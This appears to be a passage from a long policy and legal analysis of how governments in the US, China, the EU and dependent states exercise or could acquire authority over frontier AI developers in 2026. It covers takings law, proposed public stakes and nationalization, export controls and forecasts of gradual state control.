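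**Physical occupation.** In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings, even though the equipment took up very little space. By the same reasoning, a law that reserved one rack of servers in every private data center for the NSA would be a taking, though the compensation might be no more than the rent for a rack. Ordinary safety inspections are generally not takings.

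**Regulation.** A rule can also restrict the use of property so much that it amounts to a taking. The leading case is *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which a railroad wanted to build an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Court considered three factors: how much the owner lost, how much the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The railroad lost, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

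Anthropic would probably have lost a takings claim over the June shutdown. It missed 18 days of Fable 5 sales but kept selling its other models, and any company with foreign customers knows that export controls exist. A two-year ban on a new model would support a stronger claim, because the model would be nearly worthless by the end. But in 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. Courts also compare the loss with the owner's property as a whole, so a startup with one model might win a case that Anthropic would lose.

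### Trade secrets in the weights

Copying weights is hard to fit into these categories because the developer keeps its own copy but loses the ability to exclude others. The Supreme Court dealt with that kind of loss in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

To register its pesticides for sale, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research on them. The agency wanted to use the research when it considered other companies' applications, and to disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets if state law recognizes them as property. Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on when it had submitted each study. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so using or disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for studies submitted before 1972,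 when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when it submitted them knowing how the law allowed the agency to use them.

Weights that a developer keeps secret probably qualify as trade secrets, but they lose that status if published. Suppose a developer gives officials a model for the voluntary review that Trump's June order created, and the NSA keeps a copy to use for breaking into foreign networks. The developer would have a good claim if the government had promised to use the model only for testing. Because the review framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what the government promised.

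Congress could weaken future compensation claims by changing what the government promises developers. For example, it might require them to deposit their weights before release and reserve the government's right to use them. A developer that released a model under that law would be in a similar position to Monsanto after 1978, when the company submitted data to the EPA knowing that the law allowed the agency to use it.

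A developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) in response. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season, to keep prices up. It argued that growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because selling raisins, unlike selling a pesticide, is not a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for property. Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted pesticides with raisins, which he called "a healthy snack." A court would have to decide which of the two a frontier model resembles. Mythos 5 looks more like the pesticide because it can find and exploit software flaws. The developer would have a stronger case for comparing a model to raisins if the model mostly drafts emails.

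Compensation for a copied model would depend on what officials did with the copy. If they only ran it on their own networks, the developer would mainly lose license fees. If they gave it to a competitor or let it leak, the developer could lose most of the model's value.

### Using patents and copyrights and paying afterward

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the federal government can use a patented invention or copy a copyrighted work without permission. The owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order to stop the use. The law also protects contractors from infringement suits when they act for the government with its consent.

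The government can win concessions from a company by threatening to use the law. During the anthrax scare of 2001, the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price by almost half.

The statute would help the government less with a frontier model, because it does not cover trade secrets. Patents are public, but a right to use weights does not help an agency that has no copy, and the statute does not require the developer to provide one. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, because they are set by a training process rather than written by a person.

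The department had copies of Claude Gov. If it had put one on a second network in breach of the license, and if copyright covered the weights, Anthropic could have sued for money but not to have the copy removed. Human programmers wrote much of the training code, however, so copyright probably protects at least those parts. If the government ever obtained them, it could copy them and pay later.

### The Sanders bill

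In a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that the public should share in the wealth because companies built their models from the books, journalism, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He also wanted the government to have enough votes to "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, calls the transfer a tax. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centers, computing hardware for AI or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury, without payment, until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. Whenever the company later issued shares, including as employee pay, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

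A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists provided by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would also name directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit from other shareholders.

In his essay, Sanders promised the public "equal representation on each company's board", but the bill gives the commission only as many seats as its shares entitle it to. Still, because the Treasury would get half of each class of stock, at Anthropic it would presumably get a share matching the founders' special share and half of the trust's stock. That would remove the obstacle an ordinary buyer faces. It could also cause deadlock if the commission and the trust each held half the votes for the same directors.

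Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so most of the money would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other large firms. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

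The payments depend on an annual distribution of 5% of the fund's value. For a half stake in Anthropic, at the December 4 price, that would be about $54 billion a year. SmartAsset reports that the company had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss. Anthropic could not cover its part, and under the bill no payout can require the fund to sell its shares, so dividends from other companies, such as profitable chipmakers, would have to make up the difference.

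Sanders's office also says that the companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The Treasury would have no money at risk, but payments to the public would shrink if the fund lost value.

**A tax or a taking.** Taxes are not ordinarily takings, but opponents would cite the raisin case, in which growers also had to hand over part of what they owned. Supporters could reply that shareholders give up no shares, because the company issues new ones. The distinction makes little economic difference. If Anthropic doubled its share count overnight and got nothing in return, a $120 share would be worth about $60.

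The word "excise" in the bill also matters because the Constitution requires a "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning land, to be divided among the states by population, but exempts an excise on an activity. Sanders describes his tax as one on "systemically important AI activity", but its size depends on the company's stock, which makes it look more like a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress may tax holdings or wealth without dividing the tax among the states. If a court treated the transfer as a taking instead, the government might owe the $1.08 trillion for half of Anthropic that the bill was meant to avoid paying.

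Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1000 a Month* (2026) criticized the bill's revenue test for covering companies that have never made a profit. That criticism is right, and $200 million is a low threshold for an industry with trillion-dollar companies. The article also wrongly said that the test counts money from all sources, when the bill counts only receipts from AI businesses.

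Analysts told The Center Square that American companies would move abroad. The bill would still treat a company that moved as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders kept most of the stock, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States, unless it had substantial operations in its new home country. These rules would cover a company that moved only on paper, but they would not stop its researchers from starting a new company abroad.

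The bill was unlikely to pass under Republican control, as Mollenkamp (2026) noted in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5 percent

Trump's idea is much less developed. On June 5 he told reporters that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Five days later he said he would soon meet the industry's top "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites news reports that senior officials had also held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Stan pointed out in June that no legal mechanism for such stakes existed.

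*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested each leading developer give the government a 5% stake. OpenAI's share would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or roughly $125 for each American. A 50% stake would be worth ten times as much, so giving up 5% might be a cheap way to avoid losing half. If every developer gave up the same share, OpenAI would not fall behind its rivals.

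Altman had been thinking about state control for some time. In March, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he wondered aloud whether the government should build artificial general intelligence itself. Palantir's chief executive predicted nationalization if Silicon Valley threatened people's jobs and refused to support the military.

A company that voluntarily gives away shares has no takings claim. Mike Masnick doubts that this offer was voluntary. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The Supreme Court limits what a city can demand from a landowner in return for a building permit. It is unclear whether the same limits would apply if officials demanded shares in return for an export license or a defense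 contract, and a company that needed the license might be reluctant to challenge the demand in court.

### Waiting for a failure, or acting now

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders praised the senator's bill for its goals of democratic control and shared wealth, but disagreed with its method. In August they proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them. The government would run research and product development like a national laboratory, and local or regional bodies would run the computers like a water utility. They expect public ownership to make the models more transparent, keep advertisers out and reduce the waste of rival companies training similar models.

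Compensation would be much smaller after a collapse. In 2008 the government took 79.9% of the failing insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion loan. A judge later ruled that it had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because their stock would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, holding that the shareholder had no right to bring the claim. Even a bankrupt company's property can be expensive, however. In the Conrail case, the government settled with the owners of the old Penn Central railroad, the company from the Grand Central case, for about $2.1 billion.

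If the government took over a failed Anthropic, it would also take on the company's computing contracts, worth nearly $900 billion. It could use bankruptcy to escape some of them, but the cloud companies would lose money and the government would lose some of its access to computers.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders described frontier models as close to commodities, but investors have so far done the opposite of what the two expected. Four months later, Anthropic's shares were far above their offer price. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants nationalization now, without waiting for a crash. For Anthropic alone, that would mean paying about $2.17 trillion or finding a way around the Fifth Amendment's compensation requirement. But the government would acquire a working organization, whereas after a crash the company's best people might already have left.

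Supporters also make a moral argument. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right that AI will wreck livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. This might persuade voters, but a court would still ask what the shares were worth. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), a reply from the left in the same magazine, argues that AI exists to cheapen labor and that a change of owner would not alter this. Sanders's commission would have a duty to promote worker welfare, so it could at least vote against some uses. But it would also have a duty to keep the companies solvent, and their customers often buy AI to save on wages.

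### The government as owner and regulator

Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, opposes any public ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes "soft" nationalization, though the "soft" label usually covers control without ownership too. In either case, he argues, officials would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and competition would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

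David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has raised a related objection, that public stakes would fuse state and corporate power. If the Treasury had owned half of Anthropic during the June shutdown, for example, every 10% fall in the shares would have cost the public fund about $108 billion at December prices. Lutnick would have had a reason not to restrict Fable 5, whatever the security risk. If the government had owned shares in Anthropic but not in OpenAI, it would also have had a reason to treat Anthropic more leniently.

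Sanders replies that a handful of billionaires already make these decisions with almost no democratic input. His bill also contains some protections. Commissioners could not own AI stocks, would have to publish their votes every quarter, and could not use their votes to coordinate competing companies. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. That limit may not hold, because the Supreme Court has been cutting back similar limits since 2020. The ban on coordination would also be hard to apply when one body holds half the votes at every major competitor.

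Sanders cites the funds of Norway and Alaska as proof that public ownership works. They are good evidence for paying dividends but weak evidence for public control of companies. Norway's fund invests only abroad and generally may not hold more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares, partly to keep it from running businesses. A non-voting 5% stake in each developer would be closer to Norway's model and would address much of Sacks's objection, but it would give up most of what Sanders wants.

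### Staff and knowledge that cannot be seized

jhallard's objection is practical and would apply even if the government paid full price. A steel mill keeps producing steel under a new owner because the recipe is known. Frontier developers have no settled recipe. Training runs succeed or fail for reasons that even the staff may not understand, and much of what makes a team good is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily write down. The government can take the files, but it can't take this knowledge or, under the Thirteenth Amendment, force anyone to keep working.

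In jhallard's scenario, the government compels a developer to retrain its model, and the engineers deliver it in twice the usual time. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and managers are busy reorganizing teams. Investors lower their valuation of the company, its stock becomes less attractive as pay, and more people leave. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

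The evidence that an existing team would break up under a public owner is suggestive but thin. jhallard points to Meta, which hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up by early 2026. That shows that money alone does not create a good team, but not that public ownership would drive one away. The objection is also weaker for smaller stakes, since few engineers would resign over the Treasury holding 5% of the company and never voting.

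Schneier and Nathan Sanders reply that the United States has a long record of successful public research in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power. They would pay researchers like civil servants and let anyone unhappy with that leave. This pay policy is reasonable if the AI market has collapsed and few private companies are hiring. In December 2026, it would likely cause the government to lose staff, since many could quickly find much higher pay at a competitor. To keep them, a government that nationalized a financially healthy developer would have to match private pay or nationalize the competitors too. Even then, it could not stop people from working abroad.

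jhallard also gives the best argument against this objection. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated work is closer to an ordinary defense contractor, and the government knows how to control those. If automation goes that far, a government that waits could take over a developer without losing much when people resign. The employees would also have lost their main means of resisting a use of the model that they thought was wrong.

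## How other states exercise authority over AI developers

China's government exercises much of an owner's control over private AI developers without buying them. The European Union can demand documents from developers, fine them and take a model off its market, but most of the leading companies it regulates are foreign. Most other countries have no frontier developer, and their users depend on contracts with companies that answer to another government.

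### What China can require of a private developer

China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, are private companies. An article in The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to nationalize them because it can already direct them through licenses, state contracts, computing power and informal instructions. The article calls this "state steering". The argument is plausible but rests on few named cases. Some of these methods are well documented, while others are mostly inferred.

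Licensing is the best documented form of state authority over AI developers. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can therefore delay a release. Companies also restrain themselves. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that compliance requirements led some major platforms to suspend role-play agents that imitate people, pending further review.

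The Chinese state also invests in companies. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and got the right to name one of its three directors. Like the American golden share in U.S. Steel, the stake brings influence out of proportion to its size. ByteDance has said the stake affects only its Chinese video and news platforms, and there is no public evidence that the director has influenced an AI model.

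The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. If the report is right, Beijing can make it harder for staff who leave after a government takeover to take their knowledge abroad, although it can't make researchers do good work.

Chinese company law requires private firms to support the activities of Communist Party branches among their employees. A branch gives officials a channel into the company, but outsiders can do little more than guess what any branch has told an AI developer to do. A 2017 law also requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work. Officials are not known to have used it to obtain model weights, though any such use would probably be secret.

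China may also be able to use computing power to pressure developers. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes a national network launched in 2021 to integrate computing resources. Officials who allocate scarce processors could slow down a developer that resisted them, but this is not a documented practice.

The Cairo Review article also finds no evidence that Chinese developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, are deeply involved in military work. But a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations.

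According to the article, if a developer became indispensable and still resisted guidance, Beijing would probably tighten licensing, require government access and issue direct instructions before any seizure. Beijing has a reason to hold back, because heavy control could deprive the companies of the talented engineers and room to experiment that they need.

Developers have some influence over the rules they must follow. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that policy researchers at technology companies, along with academics, journalists and mid-level officials, helped shape China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Companies seem to have their best chance to object while officials are still drafting the rules. Chinese law also lets a company sue an agency or ask it to reconsider a decision, but a developer that depends on the same officials for its next license has good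 reason to avoid doing either.

### China's draft export controls of October 16

China has used export law to control an AI product before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalized recommendation technology to its catalog of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

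The 2026 controls began with private talks. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Yet at a Shanghai conference that summer, the heads of Chinese labs said they were under no government pressure to close their models (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Both reports may be accurate, since officials can consult companies about a restriction without yet asking them to do anything.

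On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalog, 23 of them related to AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, requiring exporters to get a license. The prohibited AI items include technology for generating malicious code. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that they also include core technologies of large models trained on the nation's key sensitive data, and agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. The restricted items include AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and the design of some advanced AI chips.

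The commerce ministry explained the exemptions in a question-and-answer statement, which 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Under the draft, that works out roughly as follows:

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
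| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases new AI technology as open source | Automatic license |
| Installs a restricted model abroad in a cloud it owns | Automatic license |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary license |
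| Exports technology on the prohibited list | Banned |

The Chinese draft does nearly the reverse of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. The letter stopped foreigners from using hosted models online, while the draft exempts online use and focuses on transfers of the technology. A lawyer in Toronto could keep using a restricted Chinese model through its website, but a Toronto bank would have to wait for a license to get a copy for its own computers.

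The open-source exemption covers only technology that is already public. A new release would still need a license, even if Beijing grants it automatically, and officials could later make that approval discretionary without creating a new procedure. In its statement on online access, the ministry mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether foreigners could use a prohibited model online.

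The consultation closed on November 15. Until the final catalog takes effect, exporters must register before they export any technology on the draft list, and they must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the duty also covers exports still in progress on October 16. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other situations. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warned that registration could therefore affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology sales.

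By October 22, at most six days after the rule took effect, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with state television cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This speed suggests that registration is quick for companies Beijing wants to succeed abroad, but state media would have little reason to publicize a company that officials had told to wait.

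### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the union's executive body, exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Most developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

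The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can enforce these duties in several steps. It can request documents and then evaluate the model through a programming interface or, if necessary, with access to the source code. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the developer to take measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these steps "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue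 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion.

The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but those with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that lawmakers debated in 2026, mainly concerns delays for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's proposal did not change the August date for general-purpose models, so the Commission's powers over those models should now be in force.

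A developer gets a hearing before the Commission acts. It normally has at least ten working days to respond to a proposed restriction, unless the matter is urgent. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

These powers would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not govern whether a European army insists on "any lawful use" or accepts a developer's own limits. It also gives the Commission no power to make a company keep selling, so if Anthropic shut off Fable 5 again, the Commission could not order the company to turn it back on.

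### What happened to dependent states in June

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, use the June shutdown as their main example of what dependence on foreign models means. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and some businesses had to stop mid-task. Buying Fable 5 through a large cloud provider did not protect them, because the American order bound the company that supplied the model. Most also had no remedy under their contracts, because a supplier can promise to fix a technical fault but not to disobey its own government.

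Good relations did little to protect Britain's access. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but British users lost the model along with everyone else, and American organizations were the first customers to get Mythos 5 back. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, think most countries cannot rely on training their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore focus on how countries can keep access to foreign models and prepare for losing it.

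One proposal is for dependent states to negotiate continuity guarantees with the governments that control frontier models, much as countries do for energy and defense supplies. An agreement would set out public criteria for restricting access, require advance consultation, exempt allies and provide remedies if access ended anyway. Separately, developers would arrange for national cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and emergency response teams in allied states to keep access even when everyone else lost the model.

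That last proposal is the most practical. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in June, but it could easily have recognized Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Lutnick's June 26 letter similarly approved named organizations. If the two governments had agreed on a list beforehand, the British agency might have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout, assuming it was already a customer. A list would also address Washington's security concern better than a general exemption for allied citizens, because the people on it would be professional network defenders.

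A guarantee still depends on the issuing government's willingness to honor it. Woodward and Rogoyski use satellite navigation as an example. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

For that reason, they also recommend a fallback that no foreign official can switch off. Governments and operators of vital services should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, store the weights of an open model locally, and regularly test whether they can switch to it. They would also need hardware to run the model. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, recommends at least 64 processors. Suitable computing capacity would cost tens of millions to a few hundred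 million dollars, and small countries could share it.

A country that fell back on Kimi K3 would also have a weaker model. In a joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have gotten the same performance. But defenders need models that can find flaws before attackers do, and on this evidence Kimi K3 would miss many flaws.

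States that become less dependent on Washington may also become dependent on Beijing. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, ranks four Chinese models among the five best open-weight models. China's October draft cannot recall copies that governments have already downloaded, but it could affect the next version. Governments therefore have good reason to store the weights instead of relying on a hosted service or a download site.

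Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even if export controls on software tend to fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s, they fail slowly, and a country could suffer real harm during months without the best models. They also reject the objection that what happened in June was an aberration, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The warning that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the American export bureau, gave developers in July supports their view.

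### Speed, predictability and the chance to object

If a rival company showed officials how to get around a model's safeguards a week after its launch, the European Commission would probably ask for documents, test the model and give the developer ten working days to respond before restricting it. That response period alone is two weeks, while the whole American restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Without the exception for urgent cases, the developer might repair the safeguards before the Commission reached a decision.

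An official in Beijing could telephone an AI developer, and the company would probably comply that day. Outsiders might never learn of the call. Informal authority is fast because officials do not have to write down a legal basis or wait for a reply, but without a written basis, a company cannot predict the next instruction or easily appeal it.

The British or Canadian government could stop its own agencies from using the model, but a contract would not let it make the developer repair the safeguards for everyone else. If it wanted to keep the model and the US government wanted the model withdrawn, the contract would immediately fail to protect its access. Even a state that knows what a foreign developer owes it cannot predict whether the developer's government will let the developer provide it.

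The American letter of June was based on a statute, but much like the telephone call, it came with no explanation and little chance of a court hearing. China's process became somewhat more open, moving from private talks in the summer to a published draft list with a month for comments. A developer's protection therefore depends less on whether a statute exists than on whether it requires officials to publish their criteria, give reasons and hear the company before they act. The EU's law requires most of this, but its enforcement powers are only four months old, and the Commission has not yet shown how it would use them against a model it considered dangerous.

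## Whether a transfer of authority can be recognized as it happens

During 2026, American officials claimed several decision rights over frontier models and gave some of them back. Courts upheld one designation of Anthropic and struck down another. This record makes it hard to tell whether authority is moving toward the state or only going back and forth. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote about a similar difficulty in *Clawed*, published on March 2, three days after Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation.

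Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional compares the American republic to his dying father, who declined for six months after heart surgery. At the end, a machine beeped to show that his father had crossed a line the people in the room could not see. Ball concludes that dying is a process rather than an event. He thinks the republic has been dying in the same way for most of his life, from many causes, and that no machine will signal the moment of its death. In his view, the attack on Anthropic made the decline "more obvious and less deniable" to him but did not cause it.

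Ball also argues that political change has become harder to see because people who want a result soon no longer wait for Congress to pass a law. Presidents instead pursue their goals through whatever existing powers they can use. A threat, a contract clause and a letter under an old law can together achieve the same result as a new statute, without a public vote or a single dated text that everyone can read.

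One weakness of the comparison with death is that death is permanent, while governments often lose powers they have gained. Ball partly acknowledges this when he hopes for a rebirth. Someone who already believes that a decline is under way will also tend to see every setback as evidence of it.

### Boundary, detection and cause

Ball's argument raises three separate questions: whether a sharp boundary exists, whether anyone can detect the change, and whether anyone can show what caused it.

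Noon is easy to tell from midnight, even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. People can also set a boundary where none exists naturally. For example, a doctor writes a time on a death certificate partly because inheritance law requires one.

A transfer of authority can happen at a definite moment and still go undetected. If a developer signs a classified agreement that gives an agency a veto over its releases, the agency gains that authority on signing, but outsiders may not learn of it for years.

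The cause of a change may be unclear even when the change and its date are public. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, for example, may have been both voluntary and a response to a government request, and outsiders cannot tell what the company would have done if officials had not asked.

### The soft nationalization forecast

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, predicted that the US government would gain control of AI developers gradually. They rejected the idea of a new Manhattan Project, in which the government would merge the leading developers into one state program. The industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding, and companies such as Google had built their long-term plans around their AI divisions. Seizing those divisions would be expensive and provoke fierce resistance in court.

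Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine smaller measures and add to them as security worries grew, with full public ownership as a last resort. They called this process "soft nationalization" and listed thirteen groups of measures, most of them ranging from light to heavy. Oversight, for example, ranged from access to a developer's monitoring data to permanent government liaisons inside the company.

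The government has not nationalized a developer, but this is weak support because two years is a short time and few people expected nationalization. Specific measures that Cheng and Katzke listed provide better support. They included early government access to models, which President Trump's June order set up on a voluntary basis. They also included lists of approved foreign customers, and later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with organizations the government had approved, including their foreign employees. Cheng and Katzke listed minority stakes and golden shares too, and officials have discussed stakes in AI developers but have not acquired any.

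Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. Cheng and Katzke expected control to increase step by step, but it first decreased. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had published a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

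They also missed what the main dispute would be about. Every measure they listed on the uses of AI would monitor or restrict those uses, but in 2026 the Department of War fought to remove restrictions that a developer had written. Their list also omitted shutting a developer out of government work, which became the department's main means of pressure.

Their explanation assumes that officials respond to national security needs. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed about whether the department acted for that reason. If Judge Rita Lin was right that the government was punishing speech, a growing security threat is only part of the explanation.

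The broad definition of soft nationalization makes the thesis hard to refute. One early critic pointed out that most industries face plenty of regulation but are not called nationalized, and the reply conceded that the label did not fit many of the individual measures. If licensing alone were enough, the United States would have softly nationalized its drug companies decades ago. Another critic thought that the legal and economic obstacles to a full takeover would matter little if officials became seriously afraid of superintelligence. That objection is still untested. When officials worried about Fable 5 in June, they restricted it for 18 days but did not try to take over the company.

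An article in the Cairo Review gives a version that is easier to check because it puts the measures in order. It predicts that the government will first demand information, then require its permission for access and deployment, and then integrate developers into classified work. Nationalization would follow only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

The actual order was different. Claude was already running on classified networks in 2025, when the government had no general system for seeing new models before release. Lutnick's license requirement came in June 2026, about seven weeks before officials presented their framework for voluntary review. So the stages are a useful list of what governments do, but not a good way to predict what comes next.

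The article also predicted that the Fable 5 dispute would strengthen the case for a more formal review process. Officials did finish a framework in August, but Trump had ordered it ten days before the dispute began. Someone who looked only at the months after June could easily credit the dispute for a framework that was already planned.

### Whether strategic technology always ends up under state authority

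In a March 2026 paper, Grogan makes the much stronger claim that every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) comes under government authority if it changes the balance of state power, regardless of who invented it. The examples include nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

Nuclear technology seems to be the best case for this claim. Scientists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, and within a few years the US government was running a secret program to build a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of nearly all fissionable material in the country, and today no private company may build a nuclear weapon.

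But Congress later opened the civilian side to private ownership, allowing companies to own licensed reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. The government still regulates both closely, so it has kept authority while giving up ownership. It can do this partly because the technology depends on rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can find and count.

Encryption, by contrast, largely escaped government control. Governments dominated the field until the 1970s, when academic researchers began publishing strong methods. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting government agencies hold the keys. Few people wanted such a phone, and the plan failed within a few years. The government also loosened its export rules for encryption after mathematicians and programmers challenged them in court. Today billions of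 people use encryption that officials often cannot break, and Grogan concedes that the technology spread "beyond regulatory reach".

Grogan can keep encryption on the list only because the claim is limited to governments gaining authority "in national security applications". Without that limit, encryption would be a counterexample. The National Security Agency does decide which encryption protects American military secrets. But a government normally decides what its own armed forces use, so the limited claim is close to a truism and gives no reason to expect the state to take control of civilian models.

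Justifying the word "every" also requires a list of technologies made before their outcomes were known, but Grogan chose the examples afterward. The claim has no deadline, so a defender can always say that a technology still in private hands has not been transferred yet.

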